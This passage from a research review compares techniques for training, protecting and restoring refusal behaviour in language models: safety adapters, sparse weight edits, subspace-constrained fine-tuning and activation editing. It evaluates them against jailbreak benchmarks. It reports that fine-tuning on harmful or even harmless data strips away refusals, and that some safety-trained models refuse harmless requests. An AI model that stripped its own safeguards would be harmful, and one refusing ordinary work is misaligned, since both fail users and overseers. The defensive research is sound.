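Results differ for larger instruction-tuned models. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained adapters on three of them, using 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers and no general data. They compared these adapters with full fine-tuning, both on the same data and with 12,000 general examples added. The table shows the percentage of WildJailbreak prompts that succeeded, along with percentage scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MATH-500, a mathematics test.

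| Model and training | Jailbreak success | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.1 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| Full, mixed data | 16.3 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| Adapter, safety data only | 7.8 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.1 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| Full, mixed data | 15.3 | 63.4 | 42.0 |
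| Adapter, safety data only | 0.5 | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 56.7 | 56.8 | 10.0 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| Full, mixed data | 29.4 | 55.5 | 14.4 |
| Adapter, safety data only | 7.2 | 53.4 | 12.6 |

The adapters blocked most jailbreaks with little loss in the other scores. Two of the fully fine-tuned models scored below 10% on MMLU, where random guessing among four options gives about 25%. They had evidently stopped answering, and Mou and colleagues confirm that such models often refused harmless instructions.

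They also tested adapters as patches that developers could add whenever testers discover new attacks. They divided 15 kinds of jailbreak into three groups and trained on each in turn. In Llama 3.1 8B, jailbreak success fell from 18.3% to 10.8% after the first round, 5.8% after the second and 1.5% after the third, while MMLU fell by less than one point. Full fine-tuning lowered jailbreak success only to 8.7% and lost almost ten points on MMLU. The comparison is not quite fair, because the full fine-tuning used direct preference optimisation, which also gave weaker protection in their other experiments.

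Mou and colleagues explain geometrically why safety training with adapters does little harm to a model's other abilities. They used singular value decomposition to find the eight input directions to which each original matrix responds most strongly, and did the same for each update. If the two sets are perpendicular, the update doesn't change the matrix's response to inputs along its main directions. The greatest similarity between the sets was typically below 0.1 for adapters and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. The adapters' updates were larger than those from full fine-tuning in most layers, yet they shifted the model's activations less on harmless prompts.

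A similarity below 0.1 is weaker evidence of a special safety subspace than it sounds. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.016, so an update unrelated to the original weights would also be nearly perpendicular to them. Adapters trained on finance and programming overlapped more with the original weights than those trained on refusal, and did more damage to general abilities. This is better evidence that refusal is distinctive, although the comparison covered only one model.

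Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the geometric idea directly by removing the part of each rank-4 adapter update that overlapped with the 64 strongest directions of the original weights. Safety fell until they scaled up the rest of the update. With that scaling, the trade-off improved in mathematics and science but not consistently in programming. Overlap with the original weights therefore seems to explain only a small part of the trade-off.

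### Choosing the directions in advance

An ordinary adapter learns its directions during training, so nobody knows beforehand what they will represent. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose SAILS in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*. This method chooses the directions from the features of a sparse autoencoder, each of which ideally represents one concept. Every feature has a decoder direction, the direction it contributes when the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations.

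The method first runs the model on safe and unsafe answers and selects the features whose average activity differs most between them. It then reduces these features' decoder directions to a small set of perpendicular directions that preserves most of their variation. These perpendicular directions become the starting columns of the adapter matrix B, which would normally start at zero. Training can then change both adapter matrices as usual.

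Wang and colleagues used rank-16 adapters to train three models that had not yet had safety training. The table shows the percentage of the models' answers to a set of harmful prompts that a judge model rated safe.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | Ordinary adapter | SAILS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 89.2 | 87.6 | 96.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.2 | 92.4 | 99.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.8 | 92.0 | 99.2 |

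SAILS was clearly the safest on this test. An automated jailbreak attack on Gemma 2 9B also succeeded less often with SAILS (13.1%) than with an ordinary adapter (20.3%). Wang and colleagues' explanation is less convincing. In the version published in July 2026, they still state that ordinary adapters consistently do worse than full fine-tuning, because safety directions are entangled with unrelated concepts. But the two methods did about equally well in their own results, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman, whom they cite for the claim, found the two comparably safe.

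Their supporting theorem has a similar weakness. It shows that the difference between average activations on safe and unsafe answers is a single direction, and so can't recover a safety subspace with several dimensions. But an ordinary rank-16 adapter learns up to sixteen directions through training and doesn't use this difference.

Wang and colleagues also disagree with Xue and Mirzasoleiman about rank. With SAILS, 86.2% of Gemma 2 2B's answers were safe at rank 1, 96.8% at rank 16, and 92.4% at rank 32. The two findings may differ because a model without earlier safety training has more to learn than one whose refusals have only weakened.

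The adapter's directions are interpretable mainly at the start of training. They rotated by an average of 41 to 54 degrees as the adapter trained, so they no longer matched the features they came from. A penalty that discouraged drift cut the rotation to between 10 and 13 degrees but made the smallest model slightly less safe. Some of the "safe" behaviour was also strange. When asked how to smuggle drugs, one model asked who the user's favourite superhero was, then said it didn't understand. Wang and colleagues count deflection and confusion among the model's refusal patterns, so a near-perfect score doesn't mean the model refused sensibly.

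### Scaling the adapter by risk

An adapter that is always active can change answers to harmless prompts too. *CLEAR* (2026) adds a gate, a small network that estimates how risky each prompt is and adjusts the adapter's strength accordingly. For an input h to a matrix W with adapter update ΔW, the output is:

h′ = (W + gΔW)h

At g = 0 the adapter has no effect and the original model is unchanged, at g = 0.1 the adapter has a tenth of its full effect, and at g = 1 it has its full effect.

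The model first processes the prompt with the adapter switched off. The gate computes g from the activations of three layers, and g then stays fixed for the whole answer. The gate is trained on harmful and harmless prompts, with extra weight on disguised harmful prompts and on harmless ones that look suspicious. The adapter is trained only on harmful prompts paired with safe answers.

In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the gated adapter reduced the success rate of HarmBench's harmful requests from 32.3% to 0.5%. An ordinary adapter reduced it to zero, but it also lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 75.1% to 66.7%, while the gated one lowered it to 73.5%. The ordinary adapter's loss is much larger than Mou and colleagues found for such adapters on models of similar size. Instruction tuning evidently doesn't determine whether an adapter substantially harms a model's other abilities, and the training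 data and the matrices the adapter modifies may matter as much.

The gate did not help on every measure. In Gemma 2 2B, the gated adapter raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 4.8% to 9.6%, while the rate was 4.4% with the ordinary adapter. The gate also separated safe and unsafe prompts only weakly in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, where the average g was less than 0.1 higher for unsafe prompts. The difference rose to 0.24 at 7 billion parameters. In the smaller models, the adapter must have been almost equally active for both kinds of prompt, yet it still blocked nearly all the HarmBench requests and reduced accuracy only slightly, so the gate's selectivity can't explain much of that result.

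The gate also creates a new point of failure, because the adapter has little effect when an unsafe prompt gets a low g. Since g stays fixed once the answer begins, the adapter can't become stronger if the answer turns harmful partway through.

### Editing a sparse set of weights

A refusal update can also be sparse instead of low-rank. In weight steering, a method by Fierro and Roger (2025), developers fine-tune one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another copy away from it. They subtract the second copy's weights from the first's, which cancels much of what both copies learned, then add a multiple of the difference to the original model:

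θ′ = θ₀ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

The number α sets the strength. The result is an ordinary model with no adapter attached.

In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) restrict this change to a circuit, a small part of the network that seems to produce refusals. To find it, they run the model on a harmful prompt followed by the opening words of a refusal, then on the same prompt followed by the opening words of a compliant answer. They estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes to the difference in what the model predicts next, and select the top 15% or 20%. They then train one copy of the model to refuse and another to comply, changing only the output weights of the selected neurons. The final edit affects less than 5% of the model's weights.

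They tested edits for five categories of request: crime, hate, health, legal advice and sexual content. They used two controls to measure how much the choice of neurons matters. One applies weight steering to the output weights of all MLP neurons, and the other selects the lowest-scoring neurons. The table shows refusal rates in percent, averaged over the five categories.

| Edit | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless | Gemma 3 4B, harmful | Gemma 3 4B, harmless |
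|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 1.2 | 22.6 | 0.4 |
| All MLP neurons | 65.0 | 8.3 | 65.9 | 5.2 |
| Highest-scoring neurons | 65.0 | 5.6 | 69.0 | 5.6 |
| Lowest-scoring neurons | 44.7 | 1.3 | 65.4 | 8.2 |

Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that the circuit makes the edit selective. The Llama results partly support this, since editing the highest-scoring neurons produced many more refusals than editing the lowest-scoring ones. However, most of the advantage over editing every neuron comes from the crime category, where the model refused 2.6% of harmless prompts instead of 15.4%. In Gemma, editing the lowest-scoring neurons produced nearly as many refusals of harmful prompts as editing the highest-scoring ones, so training could evidently install refusals almost anywhere in those layers. All these results come from a single training run per setting.

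The edits did not stay within their categories either. In Llama, an edit trained only on crime raised refusals of sexual requests in another test from 67.5% to 97.5%. The circuits for different categories shared many neurons. On average, 57% of the combined neurons of two circuits were in both, compared with about 11% for random selections of the same size. The Llama circuits lay mostly in the first few layers and the last one, whereas Xue and Mirzasoleiman had the most success with adapters in the middle layers. The neurons that already distinguish a refusal from a compliant answer may not be the best place to train new refusals.

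### Is a refusal adapter a value component?

A refusal adapter is a value component in the sense that developers train it for one behaviour and can detach it to recover the original model. A circuit-restricted edit also has a known location, but the developer must keep a copy of the old weights to undo it.

The adapter doesn't account for all of the model's refusals, though. Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 88.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts before *CLEAR* added the adapter. Deleting the adapter removes only the refusals it added, and inspecting it doesn't show how the model produces the others.

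A rank-1 safety adapter probably contains little knowledge of what is harmful. Xie and colleagues raised the average safety score of s1.1-7B from 38.3% to 89.3% by fully fine-tuning it on ten DirectRefusal examples. Ten examples can't cover the range of harmful requests in the tests, so the model must already have been able to recognise many of them, and training mainly taught it to decline. The same reasoning applies to a rank-1 adapter trained on the same kind of data. The gate in *CLEAR* also supports this, because it estimates risk from the frozen model's activations, before the adapter has any effect.

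A refusal adapter therefore seems to control how readily a model declines, while most of the judgment about what to decline stays in the frozen weights. If those weights don't represent a disguised request as harmful, an adapter trained only on direct requests may have no signal to respond to. Mou and colleagues trained an adapter on jailbreaks and it blocked most new ones, so an adapter can learn to respond to disguised requests. It may have learned to recognise the harm behind the disguise, or only to decline prompts that look like jailbreaks. Tests of knowledge and mathematics can't show which it learned.

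## Can a protected subspace keep later fine-tuning from damaging safety?

Later fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data is harmless, whether those refusals come from a safety adapter or from the original weights. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a Llama 3 chat model complied with 75.4% of harmful requests after full fine-tuning on 100 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. Two other versions of the model complied with none of the requests before this training, and with 85.7% and 59.6% afterwards. The same training did much less damage to two other skills the models had learned.

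Li, Si and colleagues (*SaLoRA*, 2025) looked inside Llama 2 7B Chat to find out why fine-tuning damages safety. They trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to recognise harmful prompts paired with safe answers. After they fine-tuned the model with ordinary adapters, the same classifier's accuracy fell by more than 10% at every layer. Fine-tuning had evidently changed the activations that mark such cases, which may be why the model stopped refusing.

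The amount of damage varies with the data and the training settings. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that He and colleagues weakened safety by training on harmless examples selected for resembling harmful ones in their activations or gradients. In *Benign Samples Matter!*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that harmfulness rose with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and then levelled off. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models on harmless tasks for five passes through the data. Safety generally worsened in the first two passes and then improved, and both 8-billion-parameter models ended up about as safe as they began. A defence can therefore look better or worse depending on the fine-tuning run it is compared with.

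### Safe LoRA

One kind of defence limits the directions in which fine-tuning may change the weights. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, apply such a limit after training, separately for each matrix that has an adapter:

1. Subtract the unaligned model's weights from the aligned model's: V = W_aligned − W_unaligned. The public base and chat versions of a model usually serve for this.
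2. Compute C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.
3. Multiply the adapter's update ΔW by C, and calculate the cosine similarity between CΔW and ΔW.
4. If the cosine is below a chosen threshold, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise leave it alone.

Suppose alignment changed only the first direction, with V = diag(1, 0), a matrix with 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Then VVᵀ = diag(1, 0) and ‖V‖ = 1, so C is also diag(1, 0). If the update is (3, 4), multiplying it by C gives (3, 0). These vectors have lengths 5 and 3, so the cosine between them is (3 × 3 + 4 × 0)/(5 × 3) = 0.6. Safe LoRA therefore replaces (3, 4) with (3, 0) if the threshold is 0.7, but keeps (3, 4) if the threshold is 0.5.

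Hsu and colleagues hypothesize that updates damage safety when they point away from the alignment directions. Safe LoRA therefore keeps the part of the update that lies along those directions.

Safe LoRA needs no data and no further training. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on about 50,000 Alpaca examples raised its harmfulness, as rated by GPT-4 on a scale of 1 to 5, from 1.06 to 2.25, and Safe LoRA brought it down to 1.09. Hsu and colleagues also tested fine-tuning on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. With a threshold of 0.35, Safe LoRA replaced seven (about 11%) of the adapter's updates. Harmfulness fell from 2.63 to 1.30, while the score for summaries fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%, compared with 34% before fine-tuning.

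### Constraints set before training

SaLoRA sets its constraint before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues run the model on about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers and find the 32 main directions of each adapted matrix's outputs. A fixed matrix then removes those directions from whatever the adapter adds. If the first axis were the protected direction in the example above, only (0, 4) would remain, which is the part that Safe LoRA discards. The two methods estimate their subspaces differently, but it is still odd that opposite constraints both protect safety.

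SaLoRA doesn't need the unaligned model, which a developer may not have released. However, its constraint on fine-tuning makes the new task harder to learn. Li and colleagues compensate by starting the adapter from directions that already matter for that task. Without this step, SaLoRA did worse than an ordinary adapter on commonsense questions.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, propose GuardSpace, which constrains the inputs an adapter can respond to instead of the outputs it can produce. They record the activations X that enter each matrix while the model reads 520 harmful prompts. The null space of these activations is the set of input directions in which none of them has any component. A projector P confines the adapter to this null space, so that for the recorded prompts:

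BAPX = 0

The adapter doesn't change the model's response to those prompts, however much A and B change during training. For example, suppose every harmful prompt produces an activation of the form (x, 0), and fine-tuning would change a neuron's input weights by (3, 4). Without the projector, the neuron's output on a harmful prompt would change by 3x. The projector turns (3, 4) into (0, 4), so the output on harmful prompts doesn't change. On a harmless prompt with activation (x, y), the output can still change by 4y.

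GuardSpace also ranks the components of each matrix by how much they contribute to its outputs on harmful prompts. It freezes the strongest and builds the trainable adapter from the weakest 128.

The guarantee is exact only for the recorded prompts. With 120 recorded prompts, 24.8% of the fine-tuned model's answers to new harmful requests were unsafe. With more than about 220, 4% to 6% were. But if the sample grew until its harmful activations filled every input direction, no null space would remain and the adapter could learn nothing.

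### Corrections made after training

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LSSF*, leave the fine-tuning update in place and add a correction to it. Their method, low-rank safety subspace fusion, begins by fine-tuning a copy of the safe model on 500 harmful questions and answers. Subtracting the damaged weights from the safe ones gives a "safety vector", δ. They then run the safe model on 128 harmful requests with refusals, find the main directions of each matrix's outputs, and add only the part of δ that lies in those directions:

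θ′ = θ + αPδ

Here θ is the model fine-tuned for its new task, P is the projection, and α is the strength of the correction. The method requires harmful data and an extra training run, but the same safety vector can be reused for many fine-tunes of the same model.

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, replace Safe LoRA's all-or-nothing choice with a gradual penalty. They too start from the difference between aligned and base weights, but they derive one subspace for a matrix's inputs and another for its outputs. This splits the update into four blocks: one inside both subspaces, two inside only one of them, and one outside both. CSULoRA keeps the first block whole and multiplies each of the others by:

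γ = 1/(1 + E/E_ref)

E is the block's squared size. E_ref is the squared size of the first block plus 5% of the squared size of the whole update. Suppose the first block has a squared size of 10 and the other three have 10, 20 and 60. Then E_ref is 10 + 5 = 15, and the multipliers for the other three blocks are 0.60, 0.43 and 0.20. The largest block outside the alignment subspaces shrinks most, but no block is removed. CSULoRA needs no data, no further training and no threshold.

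### How much safety and skill survive

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on school mathematics, with unsafe examples making up 10% of the data. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to harmful prompts and the percentage of mathematics problems solved.

| Model and method | Unsafe answers | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 2.4 | 13.8 |
| Ordinary adapter | 56.0 | 23.8 |
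| Safe LoRA | 36.0 | 23.6 |
| GuardSpace | 3.6 | 28.0 |
| Qwen 2 7B, original | 4.8 | 49.0 |
| Ordinary adapter | 30.0 | 66.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 10.4 | 50.4 |
| GuardSpace | 3.2 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 2.0 | 77.2 |
| Ordinary adapter | 50.0 | 69.8 |
| Safe LoRA | 6.0 | 77.0 |
| GuardSpace | 2.8 | 70.2 |

GuardSpace kept all three models about as safe as they were before fine-tuning, with little or no loss of accuracy compared with an ordinary adapter. (Fine-tuning made Gemma worse at mathematics, so there was no gain to preserve.) The safety advantage was smaller on clean data, where Llama 2 gave unsafe answers 8.8% of the time with an ordinary adapter and 2.8% of the time with GuardSpace.

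Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained two smaller models to follow detailed instructions on 19,000 harmless examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models did not refuse and their average score on IFEval, a test of instruction following.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, not refused | Llama 3.2 3B, IFEval | Gemma 3 4B, not refused | Gemma 3 4B, IFEval |
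|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.7 | 73.6 | 2.5 | 76.5 |
| Ordinary adapter | 60.6 | 83.0 | 48.9 | 84.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1 | 80.9 | 4.0 | 85.1 |
| SaLoRA | 40.6 | 81.6 | 54.6 | 85.0 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7 | 79.2 | 1.4 | 85.8 |

CSULoRA restored refusals in both models. It kept about 60% of Llama's gain in instruction following and all of Gemma's. The safety scores come from a search for typical refusal phrases, so they don't measure how harmful the other answers were.

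The older methods look much less reliable in this table than in the papers that introduced them. SaLoRA had done well on harmless data. After training on Alpaca, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers 2.9% of the time with SaLoRA and 11.7% with an ordinary adapter. The 1,000 unsafe examples may explain SaLoRA's poor results here. Safe LoRA, with the same threshold of 0.5 for both models, worked on Gemma but failed completely on Llama.

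Zhou and colleagues report similarly large gains from safety subspace fusion. A version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to classify news stories refused only 4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. Fusion raised this to 100% and lowered the model's accuracy from 86% to 85%. RESTA, an earlier method that adds a safety vector without projecting it, raised refusals to only 51% and cut accuracy to 69%.

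Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who were not proposing a method of their own, compared Safe LoRA with ordinary adapters whose settings were chosen for the best task accuracy. In two Llama models, Safe LoRA could make answers safer but consistently lowered accuracy. The most accurate ordinary adapter for Llama 3.1 8B solved 68.5% of mathematics problems and gave harmful answers to 6.9% of safety questions. The safest version with Safe LoRA reduced harmful answers to 2.5% but solved only 49.7% of the problems, not far above the original model's 45.9%. A less strict setting solved 67.8% and gave 3.2% harmful answers. Results for Qwen models were mixed, and on a science task Safe LoRA made Qwen 3 8B both less accurate and less safe.

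Some apparent safety gains may be measurement errors. After training on multiple-choice questions, Qwen models often answered safety questions with a single letter, and the judge model rated many of these meaningless replies unsafe. On one such task, Safe LoRA lowered Qwen 3 4B's measured harmfulness from 48.7% to as little as 4.5%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found the judge unreliable on single-letter replies, so the drop doesn't show that the model became that much less harmful.

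### Are the protected directions specific to safety?

The negative result from Ponkshe and colleagues applies most directly to Safe LoRA and CSULoRA, which take their subspaces from the same difference between aligned and base weights. They conclude that constraining updates with this difference "regulates the magnitude of behavioral change, but not its ethical nature". Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that their subspace is only a proxy and may be entangled with other kinds of learning. A large gain in safety doesn't refute the negative result, because a method can improve safety even if its directions aren't specific to safety.

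GuardSpace only needs harmful prompts to leave enough input directions free for the new task, which is a weaker assumption than that some directions serve safety alone. The overlap between activations for harmful and mathematical prompts should make this harder, yet GuardSpace lost little accuracy. Both findings can hold if the overlap is mostly in the strongest directions, because a layer with thousands of dimensions has many weaker directions that an adapter can use.

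### Would a smaller update do as well?

All of these methods except safety subspace fusion remove or shrink part of the update, and smaller updates tend to do less harm anyway. Guan and colleagues suggest a lower learning rate as a simple defence. Ponkshe and colleagues removed most of the added harm even by cutting random parts of harmful updates.

Much of Safe LoRA's effect probably comes from shrinking updates, because C is not a true projection. A true projection keeps anything inside its subspace at full length. C does this in the worked example only because V has length 1. With V = diag(0.01, 0), the cosine would still be 0.6, but the replacement would be (0.03, 0) instead of (3, 0). For a square matrix with d rows, C multiplies the d main directions by factors that average ‖V‖/d, which is the root-mean-square change that alignment made to a single weight. Weights in these models are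 usually a few hundredths, and alignment changes them by less than that, so replacing an update with Safe LoRA probably comes close to deleting it.

The published scores fit this explanation. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples and then replaced all of the adapter's updates. Attack success fell from 95.8% to 3.03%, the same rate as the original model's, and a score for general usefulness returned to 6.34, compared with 6.31 originally. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Safe LoRA left Qwen and Gemma with almost the same mathematics scores as before fine-tuning.

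Hsu and colleagues also report that the exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, reduced harmfulness, but this result probably depends on how their software approximated the inverse. The matrices they adapted in Llama 2 7B are square. For a square V, the formula is either undefined, because VᵀV has no inverse, or equal to the identity matrix, which changes nothing.

Even if Safe LoRA mostly deletes updates, it may choose the right ones to delete. In the summary experiment, it replaced only seven updates (11%) but removed most of the harm and kept nearly all of the improvement. A control could delete those seven updates outright and, in a separate run, delete seven others at random. If only the first deletion matched Safe LoRA's results, the method's benefit would come from the cosine test rather than the projection.

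GuardSpace's results are harder to attribute to a smaller update. In Qwen it kept 94% of the gain in mathematics, which a much smaller update would be unlikely to do. When Zhang and colleagues removed only the null-space projector and trained Llama 2, unsafe answers rose from 3.6% to 52.0%, while mathematics accuracy barely changed, from 28.0% to 28.6%. Safety subspace fusion doesn't shrink the fine-tuning update, but it's unclear whether its chosen directions matter or whether adding a smaller multiple of the whole safety vector would also have preserved the model's accuracy. The comparison with RESTA doesn't settle this, because projection changes both the direction and the size of the vector Zhou and colleagues add.

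CSULoRA's gains are the most ambiguous, because they may come from shrinking the update. In the example with blocks of 10, 10, 20 and 60, the correction reduces the update to 44% of its original length. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues compared their method with five other defences, but not with an ordinary adapter scaled down to the same length.

Comparing projection with simply scaling down the update would take little compute. In the worked example, projection shortens the update (3, 4) from length 5 to length 3. Multiplying the update by 0.6 gives (1.8, 2.4), which also has length 3. If both methods did equally well on safety and the new task, the choice of direction would have contributed nothing. Researchers would have to try a range of multipliers to compare the two methods' safety at the same task accuracy.

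A second control keeps the subspace's size fixed and changes its directions. Ponkshe and colleagues ran this control with random subspaces, and the alignment directions did not pass. For GuardSpace, the control would need a projector built from harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues found only slight differences between three collections of prompts and a mixture of them, but they had chosen all of these to trigger the model's safety behaviour. If harmless prompts protected refusals just as well, GuardSpace would be preserving the model's existing behaviour in general, and its subspace would not be a value component.

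## Can values be steered by editing activations instead of weights?

Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and edit the activations while the model runs. The simplest edit adds a steering vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activation h at one layer, so that h becomes h + αv. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests this way. However, this edit adds the same αv for every prompt, so an input that needs a larger correction doesn't get one.

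### Representation fine-tuning

*ReFT* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2024) introduces representation fine-tuning, which freezes the model's weights and trains input-dependent edits to its activations. The edits are made at chosen layers and token positions, typically the first and last few tokens of the prompt. They still affect the answer because the model draws on the prompt's activations as it writes each new token.

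The main version, LoReFT, replaces an activation h with:

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R, W and b are all learned, and W is part of the edit, not one of the model's own matrices. The rows of R are perpendicular unit vectors that define the subspace in which the edit acts. Rh gives the activation's current coordinates in that subspace, and Wh + b gives the coordinates it should have. The bracketed difference is the change needed in each coordinate. Rᵀ converts that change into a vector with the same dimension as h, which the edit adds to h, so h changes only within the subspace.

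For example, a rank-1 edit with R = (0.6, 0.8), W = (0.5, 0) and b = 4 changes the activation h = (2, 1) to (3.8, 3.4). The coordinate of h along R is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the edit raises it to 0.5 × 2 + 4 = 5 by adding 3 × R = (1.8, 2.4). For h = (5, 2.5), the coordinate rises only from 5 to 6.5, so the edit adds half as much.

Two simpler edits are special cases of this formula. If W equals R, then Wh and Rh cancel, and the edit adds the steering vector Rᵀb to h. If W and b are both zero, the edit deletes the part of h in the subspace.

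For an activation of 4,096 numbers, a steering vector has 4,096 parameters and a rank-1 LoReFT edit has 8,193. A rank-1 LoRA adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192. LoReFT still uses fewer parameters overall because it needs at most a few edits per layer, often in only some layers, whereas developers usually attach LoRA to several matrices in every layer. In LLaMA 7B, the LoReFT edits that Wu and colleagues trained had 0.031% as many parameters as the model, compared with 0.826% for LoRA.

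LoReFT averaged 80.2% on eight commonsense reasoning tests, compared with 74.7% for LoRA. It did worse on four arithmetic tests, averaging 42.6% against LoRA's 46.9%. Wu and colleagues suggest that editing the prompt's activations has less influence as the model writes a long chain of reasoning. If so, a value that a model must apply late in a long answer may be harder to instil this way than a refusal, which usually comes in the first few words.

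In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors that act on only a few prompt tokens. These vectors steered models towards chosen concepts more effectively than vectors applied to the whole sequence, and gave a better trade-off between general usefulness and resistance to attacks.

An activation edit can control a behaviour without storing most of the ability behind it. LoReFT taught Llama 2 7B to follow instructions by training only 0.0039% as many parameters as the model has, and Wu and colleagues think it may work by creating or strengthening pathways in the frozen network. If so, most of the ability lies in the frozen weights, as it seems to with refusal adapters, and an edit might stop working if those weights later changed.

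### When activation edits and weight updates are equivalent

For a single matrix M, the two can be exactly the same. If an edit adds BAh to the activation before M processes it, the output is:

M(h + BAh) = (M + MBA)h

Changing the weights by MBA would give the same result. A steering vector αv instead adds the constant αMv to the output, which is equivalent to changing the layer's bias (a fixed number added to each output) rather than its matrix.

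Real layers are more complicated because they include non-linear steps and skip connections, which add a part's input back to its output. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) worked out how small changes affect a layer's MLP. Editing the activation before the MLP acts through the same paths as changing the gate and up-projection matrices, but has no counterpart to a change in the down-projection. An edit after the MLP can supply that counterpart. They recommend editing later still, after the skip connection, because the MLP accounts for only about 40% to 70% of the size of the layer's output.

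The skip connection is also why weight updates and activation edits can't always replace each other. For example, suppose a layer outputs x + F(x), where F(x) is x for positive inputs and zero otherwise. This layer turns 2 into 4 and leaves −2 unchanged. The developer wants 2x + F(x), which turns 2 into 6 and −2 into −4.

- Fine-tuning the weights that scale F gives x + αF(x). At −2 this is always −2, whatever α is.
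- An edit after the skip connection gives β(x + F(x)). Getting −4 requires β = 2, but that turns 2 into 8.
- Using both, with α = 0.5 and β = 2, gives exactly 2x + F(x).

Adila and colleagues compared methods on six tests, mostly of reasoning and mathematics. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 1B as the average difference from full fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Method | Trained parameters (% of model) | Difference |
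|---|---|---|
| One vector per layer | 0.003 | −2.6 |
| Rank-1 edit per layer | 0.005 | −2.8 |
| Rank-8 edit per layer | 0.04 | −0.2 |
| LoReFT, rank 8 | 0.04 | −6.5 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.45 | −2.2 |

One vector per layer used about 1/150 as many parameters as LoRA and did nearly as well. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, LoRA matched full fine-tuning, while the rank-1 edit fell 0.9 points short. These tests measure skill, so they show how much a small edit can express but not whether it can encode a value. The theory is also a first-order approximation, so it may fail for large changes.

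### Keeping task edits away from refusal

Freezing the weights doesn't protect a model's refusals, because an edit learned for a new task can move the activations that produce them. RefusalGuard, which Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) introduce in *RefusalGuard*, adds a penalty to LoReFT to discourage this. They first estimate a few refusal directions at each edited layer of the aligned model. If P projects onto those directions and δ is the change that the edit makes to an activation, training minimises:

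task error + λ‖Pδ‖²

In the LoReFT example, δ was (1.8, 2.4). If the first axis were the refusal direction, the penalty would be λ × 1.8², or 3.24λ, and the 2.4 along the other axis would add nothing to it. Unlike GuardSpace's projector, the penalty still allows some movement along the protected directions if it improves task performance enough.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful examples and, separately, on harmless mathematics and medical questions. The table shows the percentage of AdvBench attacks that succeeded and the percentage of answers rated at or near the maximum for harmfulness. Accuracy is for mathematics in the first four rows and medicine in the last two.

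| Training data and method | Attack success | Most harmful rating | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, ordinary adapter | 70.5 | 67 | 76.0 |
| Harmful examples, RefusalGuard | 0.9 | 21 | 67.0 |
| Mathematics, ordinary adapter | 36.0 | 42 | 81.0 |
| Mathematics, RefusalGuard | 3.5 | 24 | 79.3 |
| Medicine, ordinary adapter | 35.0 | 42 | 79.2 |
| Medicine, RefusalGuard | 4.0 | 24 | 77.5 |

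After training on the harmful examples with RefusalGuard, fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded, but about a fifth of the answers still received the worst harmfulness ratings. The published attack success and refusal rates add up to 100%, so the attack success rate may measure only whether an answer looked like a refusal. RefusalGuard improves both measures, but the harmfulness ratings suggest a much smaller gain than the attack success rates do.

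The model could not have learned mathematics from ten harmful examples, so the nine-point gap in accuracy suggests that RefusalGuard's edit also disturbed a skill the model already had. The gap was only about two points when the training data was useful.

Varying the penalty's strength, λ, shows that the penalty itself reduces attack success, beyond any effect of switching from weights to activations. In one series of runs, attack success was 41% with no penalty, 12% at λ = 0.1 and 7% at λ = 0.5. The model's rate before fine-tuning was also 7%. The usefulness score fell from 78.1% to 77.2% and then 74.9%. A control with random directions, like the one Ponkshe and colleagues ran, would test whether the refusal directions themselves matter.

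### Editing only the inputs that need it

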